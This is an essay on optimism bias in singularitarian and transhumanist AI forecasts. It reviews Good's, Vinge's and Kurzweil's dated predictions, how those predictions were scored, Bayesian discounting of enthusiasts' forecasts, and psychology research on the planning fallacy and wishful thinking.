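# Optimism bias in singularitarian and transhumanist forecasts, and how to correct for it in AI timelines

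## What counts as optimism bias in a forecast about AI

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines more intelligent than people take over invention, and change becomes too fast for anyone to foresee what follows. A singularitarian expects such an event and usually welcomes it or works towards it. A transhumanist favours using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, disease and bounded intelligence. Critics often say that because both groups look forward to these changes, they underweight the obstacles and predict the changes too early. This criticism also matters to people outside both groups, because anyone estimating when advanced AI will arrive has to decide how far to discount enthusiasts' forecasts.

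"Singularitarian" and "transhumanist" both began with narrower meanings. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000) required a singularitarian to find greater-than-human intelligence desirable and to work for its creation. He now calls everything he wrote in 2002 or before, including this text, completely obsolete. Others use the word more loosely, as steven0461, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala note in *Singularitarianism*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong. The looser sense is more useful for judging forecasts because it includes people who expect a singularity but do nothing about it.

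Nick Bostrom (2003), in a World Transhumanist Association FAQ, described transhumanism as a movement whose members believe that people can and should use reason and technology to fundamentally change the human condition, above all by ending ageing and strengthening the mind. People can hold this view without predicting when these changes will happen. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) reports that some transhumanists think a singularity is likely, while others think it more probable that progress in AI will never bring any very sudden and dramatic change.

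### Where the dates began

People were predicting when machines would think before there were singularitarians. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) starts its history with Alan Turing, who estimated in 1950 that by 2000 machines would pass as human in 30% of typed conversations with an interviewer. Singularitarian forecasts with dates begin with the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

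Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intellect far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In his conclusions, Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century.

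Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is that if an ultraintelligent machine is built, better ones will follow. This does not show how long the first one will take, so a reader can accept the argument without accepting his date. Good expected that by about 1980 the achievements of people and computers working closely together would attract large grants and large computers would run at a billion pulses per second. He also compared the computer with the brain, whose billions of neurons work in parallel, and guessed that the machine would need a very large artificial neural network. He did not derive a year from any of this, and he said that his conclusions were mostly opinions.

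The most quoted forecast is from the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. His abstract for *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) opens: "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." Shortly after that, he wrote, the human era would end. In the body of the paper, he predicted that superhuman intelligence itself, not only the means to create it, would arrive within thirty years. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

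The thirty years in the abstract end in 2023, but Vinge's range runs to 2030, so quoting only the abstract gives him an earlier and more precise forecast than the one he made. He also described how he might be wrong altogether. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of the time might fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. In that case, he expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s, and "we might never see a Singularity".

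### Too early and too rosy

"Optimism" in AI forecasts can refer to two different errors. Date optimism is predicting that a technology will arrive earlier than it does, whether or not the forecaster wants it. Outcome optimism is expecting its results to be better than they turn out to be. Only later events can show whether a forecaster made either error. Until then, we can only classify forecasts by whether they predict early or late arrival and good or bad results, and all four combinations occur.

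Good expected the machine soon and was, on balance, hopeful. His paper opens with the statement that the survival of man depends on building one early, although he conceded that the human race might become redundant and, when he tried to put a value on the machine, that "the sign is uncertain". Vinge also expected it soon, but feared much of what he expected. He counted physical extinction among the possible results, thought it might not be the scariest, and wrote that he would sometimes be more comfortable watching from a thousand years away. The transhumanists in Bostrom's history who want radical enhancement and foresee no sudden change from AI are hopeful but do not expect the machine soon. A forecast can also be both late and fearful, like that of an imaginary engineer who expects no such machine before 2150 and thinks that people will lose control of it when it comes.

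A forecast can be too early without being wishful. If 2030 passes without superhuman intelligence, Vinge's prediction will have been too early, but wishful thinking will explain little of the error because he dreaded a good part of what he predicted. Frightened people can extrapolate a hardware trend too far just as hopeful people can, or spend too much time among others who expect the same thing. An adjustment applied only to hopeful forecasters will therefore miss dates that are too early for these other reasons. Some forecasters separated the question of timing from the question of whether the outcome would be good. The Singularity Institute, a research group that worked on the risks of an intelligence explosion, said that it did not know exactly when one would occur and that predicting whether it would go well or badly was not its job.

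### Four errors that share a reputation

Psychologists have names for several ways of going wrong about the future, and writers on AI tend to use them interchangeably.

*Unrealistic optimism* is expecting one's own future to be better than the facts warrant. *Warmth and competence predict overoptimistic beliefs for out-group but not in-group members* distinguishes two forms, following a review by Shepperd, Klein, Waters and Weinstein. The absolute form is an estimate that is too favorable compared with an objective standard, such as the true odds of a lottery. The comparative form is thinking oneself luckier than other people.

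The *planning fallacy* is underestimating how long one's own project will take, even when one knows that similar projects ran late. It applies most directly to people who are building AI, and only by extension to outside forecasters.

*Desirability bias* is giving an event a higher probability because one wants it to happen. *What will mobile and virtual work look like in the future?* collected experts' ratings of possible futures and found a correlation of 0.43 between desirability and estimated probability. Such a correlation is weak evidence of desirability bias, because people may also come to like what they already expect.

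*Overconfidence* is putting too much probability on too narrow a range, wherever that range lies. Armstrong and Sotala remark that AI predictions are "as confident as they are diverse". A philosopher who is certain that AI is impossible can be as overconfident as an engineer who is certain it will arrive next year.

The most famous of these findings is also the least useful here. When psychologists say that people are unrealistically optimistic, they usually mean the comparative form, in which people rate their own prospects as better than other people's. That comparison doesn't fit the arrival of advanced AI, which would not happen to one person and not to others. The finding itself is also disputed. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) reports five studies that controlled for statistical artefacts in the standard method, because unbiased answers can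 produce the same pattern of data. The studies found no remaining optimism, and in two of them people overestimated the chance of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones. These results don't address the absolute form, but they do mean that "psychology has shown everyone to be an optimist" is not a good reason to discount an AI forecast.

### What a timeline contains

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of capability. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks AI has a 50% chance of having reached that level. The quartiles are the dates by which the probability reaches 25% and 75%. The forecaster may also assign some probability to "never", which moves the median and quartiles later by more than people expect.

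A hypothetical forecaster gives AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2035, 40% by 2045, 50% by 2060 and 75% by 2120, with a 20% chance that it never arrives. Her median is 2060. If an interviewer instead asks her when AI will arrive, assuming that it does, her median becomes 2045, because 40% is half of the 80% chance she gives to AI ever arriving. The two medians are fifteen years apart, though she hasn't changed her mind. If she had put 30% on never, her unconditional forecast would have no upper quartile, because the probability of arrival would never reach 75%.

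The old forecasts carry much less information than this. Good's "more probable than not" puts his median before the end of the century but doesn't indicate the spread. Vinge gave a range without saying how likely it was to contain the date. An arrival in 2040 would be a serious miss if he meant 90%, but unremarkable if he meant 50%, since half of such ranges should miss. He also mentioned "never" as a real possibility but gave it no probability.

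Bias is a property of a set of forecasts, or of a method that keeps producing them, so a single failed forecast can't prove it on its own. Even when a forecaster's medians are exactly right, the event will come after the median half the time. The twentieth century ended without the ultraintelligent machine that Good forecast, but that alone doesn't show whether he was biased or unlucky.

Timelines also differ greatly in the target they forecast. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known singularitarian author, predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Good's target was a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at everything intellectual. In surveys, AI researchers forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Someone who predicts 2029 for the Turing test and someone who predicts 2060 for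 HLMI may have the same beliefs about the future.

The choice of milestone can change a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND review that language models largely drafted and researchers checked. It reports that one survey of AI researchers produced medians of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for the full automation of labour, 69 years apart. Different framings of the same definition can move the answer by another ten to fifteen years.

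A simple check can show whether two people really disagree. When one target includes another, the harder one cannot come first, so a person's probability for the harder target by a given year should not exceed their probability for the easier one. Suppose Ann's median is 2040 for machines that do every task, and Ben's is 2070 for machines that do most office work. Their different definitions cannot explain the gap, because Ann must think machines are at least 50% likely to do most office work by 2040. If Ann's date were 2070 and Ben's 2040, they would have to forecast the same target before anyone could tell whether they disagreed. People often still disagree after this check. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

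### What it is worth to hear "soon"

Suppose someone with a forecast of her own hears a commentator announce that advanced AI is near. How far should she move? Bayes' rule gives the answer, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 20% is 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The rule is then:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

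The prior is the probability before the evidence, and the posterior is the probability after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

Suppose "near" means within ten years, and the prior probability that AI is near is 20%. An enthusiastic commentator says "soon" 90% of the time when AI is near and 80% of the time when it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, so hearing him say "soon" raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.281 and the probability from 20% to 22%. Despite the impressive 90% figure, his forecast is very weak evidence, because he would probably have said "soon" even if AI were not near.

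A second commentator says "soon" 60% of the time when AI is near and 10% of the time when it is not. She misses more real arrivals than the enthusiast does, but her "soon" is stronger evidence. Her likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 1.5, so a 20% belief that AI is near rises to 60%. Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 1,000 such situations, AI is near in 200. The enthusiast says "soon" in 180 of those and in 640 of the other 800, so he is right 180 times out of 820, or about 22%. The second commentator says it in 120 of the 200 and in 80 of the 800, so she is right 120 times out of 200, or 60%.

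An enthusiast's rare "not soon" deserves more attention than his usual "soon". He says "not soon" half as often when AI is near (10% of the time) as when it is not (20%), so hearing it lowers a 20% belief that AI is near to 11%. Hearing "soon" raises that belief only to 22%. His motives don't affect the calculation, so an alarmist who said "soon" at the same rates out of dread would raise the belief by the same two points.

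In his paper on ultraintelligent machines, Good insisted that a rational person takes both prior probabilities and likelihoods into account in every practical inference, and he called the logarithm of a likelihood ratio the "weight of evidence". He also saw that odds of zero stay at zero whatever likelihood ratio multiplies them. So someone who is certain that AI will never come cannot learn from evidence that it is approaching. According to a Gizmodo account of his life, Good raised his own probability that God exists from zero to "point one" so that evidence could in principle change his mind.

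The hard part in practice is finding the two rates. Platt's complaint to Vinge, that enthusiasts had said "soon" for thirty years while AI was not near, suggests a high rate of false alarms. The failed forecasts contain no information about how often enthusiasts say "soon" when AI really is close, because it wasn't close in any of those cases.

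## How past singularitarian and transhumanist predictions scored

Good and Vinge made only a few dated forecasts, too few to show how often forecasters like them predict events too early, but Ray Kurzweil has made hundreds. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in short, unhedged statements, and the first two of those years have passed. Kurzweil is an inventor who built a reading machine for the blind and commercial speech-recognition systems. He derives his forecasts from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, under which measures of information technology, such as computing power per dollar, grow exponentially, and a new technology takes over whenever the old one reaches its limits.

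Several people, including Kurzweil himself, have graded his predictions, and the scores range from 7% to 94%. They often graded the same predictions, so much of that spread must come from differences in how they graded.

### From a book to a score

A scorer first has to decide which sentences are predictions. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, count every falsifiable statement about future AI. They advise looking for the most reasonable falsifiable version of a claim, without overstating the claims of people one dislikes or understating those of people one favours. This is difficult with some of Kurzweil's writing. John Rennie, in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), gives the example of a class of cancer drugs. The formal discussion in Kurzweil's book says only that the drugs would help to reduce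 cancer. In a separate dialogue, a character from the future reports that such treatments have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer, and Kurzweil replies that he wasn't willing to predict that. A scorer could reasonably count the dialogue or leave it out.

Splitting the text into single claims also takes judgment. In January 2010 Kurzweil counted 108 predictions in the book and rated 102 of them, or 94%, correct or nearly so. By October he counted 147 for 2009 alone. Stuart Armstrong, lead author on the 2014 paper, counted 172 for the same year.

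Armstrong treated "2009" as a round way of saying "ten years from now", so his assessors could mark a prediction true if it had come true by 2011. He also told them to ask whether the prediction would have been useful to someone in 1999 planning for the future, which is a stricter test than whether it looks impressive in hindsight.

Armstrong used several assessors because one person's reading of a loosely worded prediction is unreliable. Eighteen people volunteered and nine did the grading, according to the methods post, also titled *Assessing Kurzweil*. Each got the 172 claims in a different random order, so people who stopped early didn't all grade the same opening pages. They marked each claim true, weakly true, weakly false, false or "cannot decide". Without the last option, they would have had to guess at claims they couldn't interpret, and those guesses would have counted as hits or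 misses.

No one has established a baseline for these scores, and whether 40% is good depends on how hard the predictions were. Armstrong (2013) said in *Assessing Kurzweil* that even 30% was much better than chance. When readers asked how anyone would calculate chance here, the answer was that the comparison was a subjective impression. A fair comparison would use other people's answers to the same questions in 1999. One reader remembered marking in the margins of Kurzweil's book, in high school, whether each prediction seemed right, and offered to look for the copy.

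### Claims that distort the count

Whether a vague prediction counts as correct can depend on how generously it is read. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010, becoming so small that they would be embedded in clothing and surroundings. This was literally false. It could be read loosely to mean that phones and tablets would do much of what computers did, but Rennie points out that this was already true when Kurzweil said it, because people could buy a BlackBerry smartphone in 2002. Scorers can therefore test a generous reading by asking whether it would have made the claim true on the day the forecaster made it.

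Trivial claims raise a score without showing foresight. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One assessor marked the first claim false and the second true, so Kurzweil scored 50% on the passage even though its only surprising claim was wrong.

Compound claims, by contrast, can hide a real success. For 2019 he predicted that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms are in wide use". Neural networks were widely used by then, but genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating natural selection, were not. A strict scorer would mark the whole prediction false, even though the half about neural networks was one of the better predictions in the book.

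Predictions that depend on the same development make a forecaster's sample look larger than it is. In an invented list of 20 predictions, ten are unrelated to one another, and six of those come true. The other ten all depend on a convincing virtual-reality headset, so they come true if someone builds one and fail if nobody does. The forecaster scores 16 out of 20 (80%) with the headset and 6 out of 20 (30%) without it. Counting the ten linked predictions as one, because they rest on a single judgement about headsets, narrows the gap to 7 out of 11 (64%) against 6 out of 11 (55%).

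### The scores for 2009 and 2019

The nine volunteers made 531 assessments of the 2009 claims. They marked 146 true, 82 weakly true, 73 weakly false and 172 false, and could not decide on 58. One volunteer graded every claim and so supplied almost a third of the total, but giving each volunteer equal weight changed the results by only about a percentage point. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, graded much more harshly. Armstrong and colleagues give that result less weight because the Youtopia exercise was neither blinded nor randomised.

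Armstrong ran the exercise again in 2020 for the book's 2019 predictions, which he divided into 105 statements. Thirty-four assessors returned 3,078 assessments, and 24 of them graded every statement. More than half of the assessments were a flat "false".

| Predictions and assessors | True or weakly true | Cannot decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, nine volunteers | 42% | 11% | 46% |
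| 2009, Youtopia group | 30% | about 13% | 57% |
| 2019, 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Kurzweil's own figure for 2009 is 86%, more than double either of the first two. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010) he rated 115 of his 147 predictions entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The 86% combines the entirely and essentially correct predictions (127 of 147). By "essentially correct" he meant that he expected the prediction to come true within a year or two. He argues that this is fair because his critics were saying he was off by decades or centuries.

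Counting late predictions as correct is reasonable when answering someone who thinks the technology will never come, but not when measuring date optimism, because lateness is the error being measured. Still, the 12 late predictions explain little of the disagreement. If they are not counted as correct, Kurzweil's score is still 78%, compared with the volunteers' 42%.

Most of the gap comes from how loosely Kurzweil interprets the wording of his predictions. He marked "most portable computers do not have keyboards" correct by counting music players and cameras as computers. He marked the claim that people typically have a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies "essentially correct" by counting the printer on the desk and the separate cores inside a processor. He defended "three-dimensional chips are commonly used" by pointing to image sensors and similar components. Rennie replied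 by citing a market survey's forecast that such chips would make up only about 6% of the semiconductor market outside memory even by 2015.

Kurzweil's better argument is that critics pick out a handful of failures and don't know the latest products. The first complaint doesn't apply to Armstrong's volunteers, who assessed random samples of the full list, but the second might. Several translation apps for phones appeared in the second half of 2009, and an assessor who had never heard of them would have marked a true claim false. One of Armstrong's readers proposed showing assessors Kurzweil's case for each prediction and seeing how much their scores changed, which would separate ignorance of the products from disagreement about wording.

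Another futurist graded his team as generously as Kurzweil graded himself. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, he rated 66% of the team's forecasts from the 1990s correct and another 22% essentially correct, for a total of 88%. Armstrong and colleagues found the volunteers' 42% impressive, given how specific many of the claims were, but took Kurzweil's self-assessment as a sign that he doesn't make good use of feedback. They concluded that his model of exponential trends deserves more attention than his personal judgement.

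### What failed and what did better

Predictions about virtual reality did worst. The 2019 assessors agreed unanimously on only five claims, all false and about virtual presence, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images projected through glasses and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. These claims are linked, so some of the drop from 42% to 24% comes from counting one mistaken judgement several times.

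The assessors gave their highest accuracy ratings to claims about society, including that an underclass would still exist and that privacy would remain a major political issue. After skimming the list, a reader who had followed both rounds had the impression that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. In this reader's view, few people extrapolating from the methods of 1999 would have expected speech recognition, live captioning and translation in ordinary conversation, all of which became practical in the years before 2020. Another reader applied principal component analysis, a technique that searches for a few underlying dimensions in a mass of ratings, and found that none dominated. The strongest explained 14% of the variation.

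Some verdicts depended on the exact year. Assessors had to judge the world of 2019, but they were working in 2020, when the pandemic had suddenly moved most teaching and many meetings online. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* noticed that much of the material on remote learning was a year out. The technology had been available for years, but most people hadn't wanted to use it. Kurzweil was roughly right about what would be possible but wrong about what people would choose. *Futurism's Track Record* describes futurists in general the same way, as good at predicting what will be feasible but often too early on dates and poor at guessing which products people will want. This is an impression from reading old predictions, not from a systematic survey.

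### Ten years early, or twice too fast?

Some of Kurzweil's defenders say that he is right about what will happen but wrong about when. If so, a reader could correct his dates. One suggestion is to add ten years to every date. Another is to double the time between when he made a prediction and the date he gave, on the theory that he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does.

His 1999 predictions for 2009 can't show whether he is ten years early or whether developments take twice as long as he predicts, because both corrections give 2019. His predictions for 2019 should come true by 2029 under the first correction, but by 2039 under the second. For his 2029 predictions, the corrected dates are 2039 and 2059.

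The 2009 results already count against using either correction as a general rule. If everything arrived ten years late, hardly any of the claims for 2009 would have been true that year, apart from the trivial ones, but the volunteers judged 42% of the claims true. Many of the failures also don't look like delays. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes to be a standard material for computer circuits by 2019, but in 2020 they were still not close to rivaling silicon. His prediction that speech translation would be in common use by 2009 fits a ten-year delay much better.

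The fall from 42% to 24% is consistent with his delays growing with distance, but also with the 2019 list being bolder or with errors building up over twenty years. One commenter on the 2020 results gave the ten-year theory a 15% chance and the doubling theory 25%, which leaves 60% for neither. Armstrong expected no consistent rule, only that some predictions would be right, some premature and some wrong.

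Grading the 2019 list again in 2029 would help less than it seems, because most of the claims stay true once they come true, so the score should rise under almost any theory. Someone correcting a timeline most needs to know which claims had come true and how late each one was, and true-or-false grading at a deadline doesn't record the delays.

### Luu against Karnofsky

Two people have reviewed futurists as a group and formed opposite impressions. One of them, the programmer Dan Luu, used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing his own targets, and graded those who had made checkable predictions. None got more than 10% right. Kurzweil got 7%, with 4 correct out of 59, and the physicist Michio Kaku got 3%. Luu concluded that people don't predict well when they apply one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they know only superficially.

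In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy, argued that the record is good enough for long-range forecasts about AI to deserve attention. He asked the research group Arb to grade the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because they are famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. He considered only predictions made at least thirty years ahead, and excluded ambiguous claims and near misses from each hit rate.

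Luu objects that a near miss is still a miss. The last column below shows how much this matters by treating every near miss and every ambiguous claim in Arb's counts as wrong. This is harsher than Luu's own rule, which leaves out truly ambiguous claims.

| Author | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Hit rate if all of these are misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
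| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Even the figures in the harsh column are far above 10%, so near misses can't be the main reason the two men disagree. Arb accepted some statements that something "may well" happen, which Luu would leave out because nothing could prove them false. Luu reads the remaining statements strictly, counting a claim as false if any part of it is false, and he graded his futurists by himself. The two men also graded different people.

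Kurzweil is the only futurist whom both Karnofsky and Luu judge. Karnofsky relies on Armstrong's two assessments and calls the record between "mediocre" and "fine", too aggressive overall but with some notable hits. Luu says Karnofsky misread the 2019 data, in which the 12% marked plainly true is a share of individual assessments, not of predictions. When Luu averaged the assessors' marks for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 came out as true.

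Luu is right about what the 12% measures, but averaging the assessments, as he does, pulls disputed predictions towards the middle, which makes clear failures rarer as well as clear successes. He counts 32 of the 105 predictions (30%) as clearly false, although more than half of the individual assessments rated a prediction that way. Overall, the assessors of the 2019 list agreed on a few successes and about ten times as many failures, and were divided or lukewarm about the rest.

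Luu's point about difficulty is stronger. The predictions he marked correct for Kurzweil were mostly dull, such as no global economic collapse and wide use of cochlear implants. Someone who gets the safe claims right and the bold ones wrong shouldn't receive credit for boldness. Arb tried to account for this by rating each prediction's difficulty. On the hard predictions, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, while Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong. No one has published similar ratings for Kurzweil's list.

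The two verdicts also answer different questions. Karnofsky asks whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future, for which a success rate near one half on hard questions is enough, while Luu asks whose methods to trust. A reader setting a date for advanced AI has a narrower question, which is how much too early the forecasts tend to be. Their views on this are close. Karnofsky expects that if AI does transform this century, Kurzweil will look "pretty prescient, just on the early side", and Luu complains of growth that never kept pace with Kurzweil's expectations.

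### Longer lives, smaller machines and colonies in space

Transhumanist hopes go well beyond AI, but few come with a date, and some only seem to. A commenter on *Futurism's Track Record* attacked the economist James Miller for forecasting that people who survive to 2045 might live for millions of years. Miller replied that he was not predicting a singularity in 2045 and that the passage was a thought experiment about a magical scroll that foretells one. Someone scoring predictions from quotations would have wrongly counted the passage as a failed forecast.

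Kurzweil's 1999 book was too optimistic about life extension. It predicted that expected lifespan would rise to over one hundred by 2019. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) gives the actual figure for the United States as 78.9 years, after three years of decline.

In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil predicted that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy every year, so people would gain expected life faster than they used it up. He put the gain at the time at almost half a year per year, but according to Luu it was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. The prediction came due in 2011 and failed. Both corrections suggested for Kurzweil's dates would have moved it to 2021, but by 2016 he was already predicting 2029. In fifteen years, his predicted date had moved eighteen years later, so the event was thirteen years away instead of ten.

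Molecular nanotechnology, the hope of building machines and materials atom by atom, is harder to score. The failed forecast about nanotube circuits is related, but a nanotube chip is much less advanced than a molecular factory. Kurzweil also predicted that by 2009 researchers would have demonstrated autonomous nanoengineered machines with onboard computers. That would be a closer test, but Luu didn't grade it because he didn't know where to check.

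A third case comes from outside the movement but reflects similar hopes. In 1981 the physicist Gerard O'Neill wrote that by 2010 "or thereabouts" there would be many space colonies, with new ones under construction every year, but there were none by then.

All the checkable forecasts here were too early, and some may never come true. There are too few of them, and too many are Kurzweil's, to estimate how often transhumanists in general are right.

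### The forecast that is still open

The deadline for Kurzweil's best-known prediction has not arrived. He has consistently said that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, and he has a $20,000 bet on it. When Rennie wrote about him in 2010, neuroscientists and AI researchers were calling the timetable highly unrealistic. Expert opinion has since moved a long way towards his view. The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues cites one survey's median forecast of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, which is harder to achieve than passing for human in conversation.

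Experts have moved towards Kurzweil's 2029 date, which makes his record harder to apply, although they could be too early as well. Someone who discounted all his predictions because of those on virtual reality and lifespans would have discounted his software predictions equally, even though he seems to have done better on software, and AI is mostly software. But he based the 2029 date on the same exponential reasoning that led him to predict people living past a hundred by 2019.

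In a film Kurzweil made, an AI character fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. He has said that if this happened, he would lose his bet and his forecast would have been four years early, but he would have been much closer than the critics who thought it would take centuries.

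## How obstacles drop out of a forecast

Kurzweil's record shows that many of his dates were too early, but not why he chose them. Psychologists have mostly studied prediction in small cases, such as essays and card games, where they can soon compare a forecast with the result. Their experiments give good support to one explanation of early dates, that people predict by imagining how the work will go and seldom imagine it going wrong. The evidence that people expect things because they want them is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests.

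### Plans without problems

In the first of five studies in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students nearing the end of an honours thesis to predict when they would submit it. Four still hadn't finished two semesters later. The other 33 had expected to take 34 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than a third of the group met their best estimate. The students also predicted when they would finish if "everything went as poorly as it possibly could", and fewer than half finished even by then.

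Students who expected to take longer than the others still tended to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. A forecaster could likewise be right about which of two technologies will come first but give dates that are too early for both.

The second study tested whether students made optimistic predictions only to look diligent or to express hopes they didn't believe. It asked 104 students about ordinary tasks they meant to finish in the coming week. Those who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy made predictions just as optimistic as everyone else's. The students also seemed to believe their predictions. On average, they were 74% sure of finishing their academic projects on time, but they finished only 37% of those projects by the predicted time.

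In the third study, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about plans and how the work would progress. Only 3% were about problems that might come up, and 1% were about past problems. The students could remember earlier projects that had run late, but they explained the delays away. Raters judged the causes students gave for their own delays to be more temporary and more specific to the one project than the causes they gave for a friend's.

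A forecaster may be right that early AI forecasts failed only because computers were too slow, but this explanation lets them know the whole history of failed forecasts without changing their own forecast.

### Remembering earlier delays

If people leave the past out of their predictions, reminding them of it might help. In the fourth study, 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first described how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments, with instructions to keep this in mind. A third group did the same, then worked out when they would finish if they kept to their usual habits and wrote a plausible story in which that happened. For the fifth study, Buehler and colleagues recruited outside observers to make predictions about the students in the first group.

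| Who made the prediction | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error, in days | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with no reminder | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Students who recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Students who also linked the past to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% |
| Outside observers | 8.5 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 68% |

Recalling the past did almost nothing by itself to reduce the bias. Students who had just reported that they usually finish about a day before a deadline still predicted that they would be several days early this time. Linking the past to the present task removed the bias because predictions that were now too late balanced those that were still too early, but the typical error stayed the same size. Buehler and colleagues could not rule out that the exercise may have worked just by making people imagine a gloomier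 story.

The observers thought about obstacles far more often than the students did, and they predicted dates that were too late. This was true even of observers who saw only a student's plans, not the student's history. Most people who publish AI timelines are observers of the work, so the planning fallacy alone is a poor reason to assume their dates are too early. It is a better reason to doubt the schedules of people building the systems.

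*Backward planning*, a later paper, notes that researchers have found the same bias in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks. Somebody already knows how to do most of these tasks. Nobody has a tested list of the steps to a machine that can do every job, so it is harder to apply the remedy recommended in the essay *Planning Fallacy*, which is to ask how long similar projects took.

### Does wanting something make it seem likelier?

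Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. Wishful thinking could explain this, but Krizan and Windschitl (2007) point out in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* that people may have come to prefer the candidate they expected to win, or the same news may have shaped both their preference and their forecast. To show that desire is the cause, an experimenter has to change what people want while keeping everything else the same.

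Many experimenters have used cards to test whether people expect the outcomes they want. In a 1951 study by Marks, children knew what share of a pack were picture cards and said whether they expected to draw one. When the share was one in ten, almost half of them expected a picture card if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them a point. The effect was smaller in adults but still clear. Krizan and Windschitl combined 12 samples and found that the odds of predicting an outcome were about 2.3 times as high when it was desirable as when it was undesirable.

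The effect disappeared when experimenters asked people how likely the outcome was. Across nine samples, estimates for wanted and unwanted outcomes differed by 0.01 standard deviations on average, and about half of the results leaned towards pessimism. In *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* by Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995), people estimated the chance of drawing a given colour from a two-coloured grid or a jar of beads. Their estimates were no higher when the draw meant a gain than when it meant a loss.

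One possible reason for the difference is that people who must answer yes or no about an even chance use their preference to break the tie. The effect seemed strongest near 50%, although that trend was not statistically significant. So for AI forecasts, it is better to ask an enthusiast "How likely is it by 2040?" than "Will it happen by 2040?"

Outside games of chance, desire may slightly affect people's probability estimates. Krizan and Windschitl found a small average effect, 0.2 standard deviations, in five samples from more natural settings. Attention might explain some of these effects. In *Predicting World Cup Results*, Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar (2008) promised people money if a particular team won. Those people rated the team's chances higher than people who would be paid if its opponent won. But people also rated a team's chances higher when the researchers made it stand out without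 offering any money. If attention is enough to raise estimates, even someone who partly dreads superintelligent machines, as Vinge did, could overestimate how near they are by thinking about them all day.

Other researchers think desire is the cause. Massey et al. (2011) had people predict games between teams for months, and separated desire from other influences by comparing people who favoured different teams. Participants were as optimistic after four months as after four weeks. Experience may teach people to tell likely wins from unlikely ones but still leave them too optimistic about their own team.

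The card experiments may also understate the problem for distant forecasts. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people restrain their hopes when they know they will find out whether they were right. A card draw gives the answer within seconds, but someone forecasting AI for 2060 may never have to face the result.

### Good news and bad news

Desire might instead affect how people respond to new evidence. In studies by the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and colleagues, people estimated their own risk of various misfortunes, learned how common each one was, and then estimated again. They changed their estimates more when the news was good. If AI enthusiasts did this, they would make their predicted dates much earlier after a breakthrough but only slightly later after a failure.

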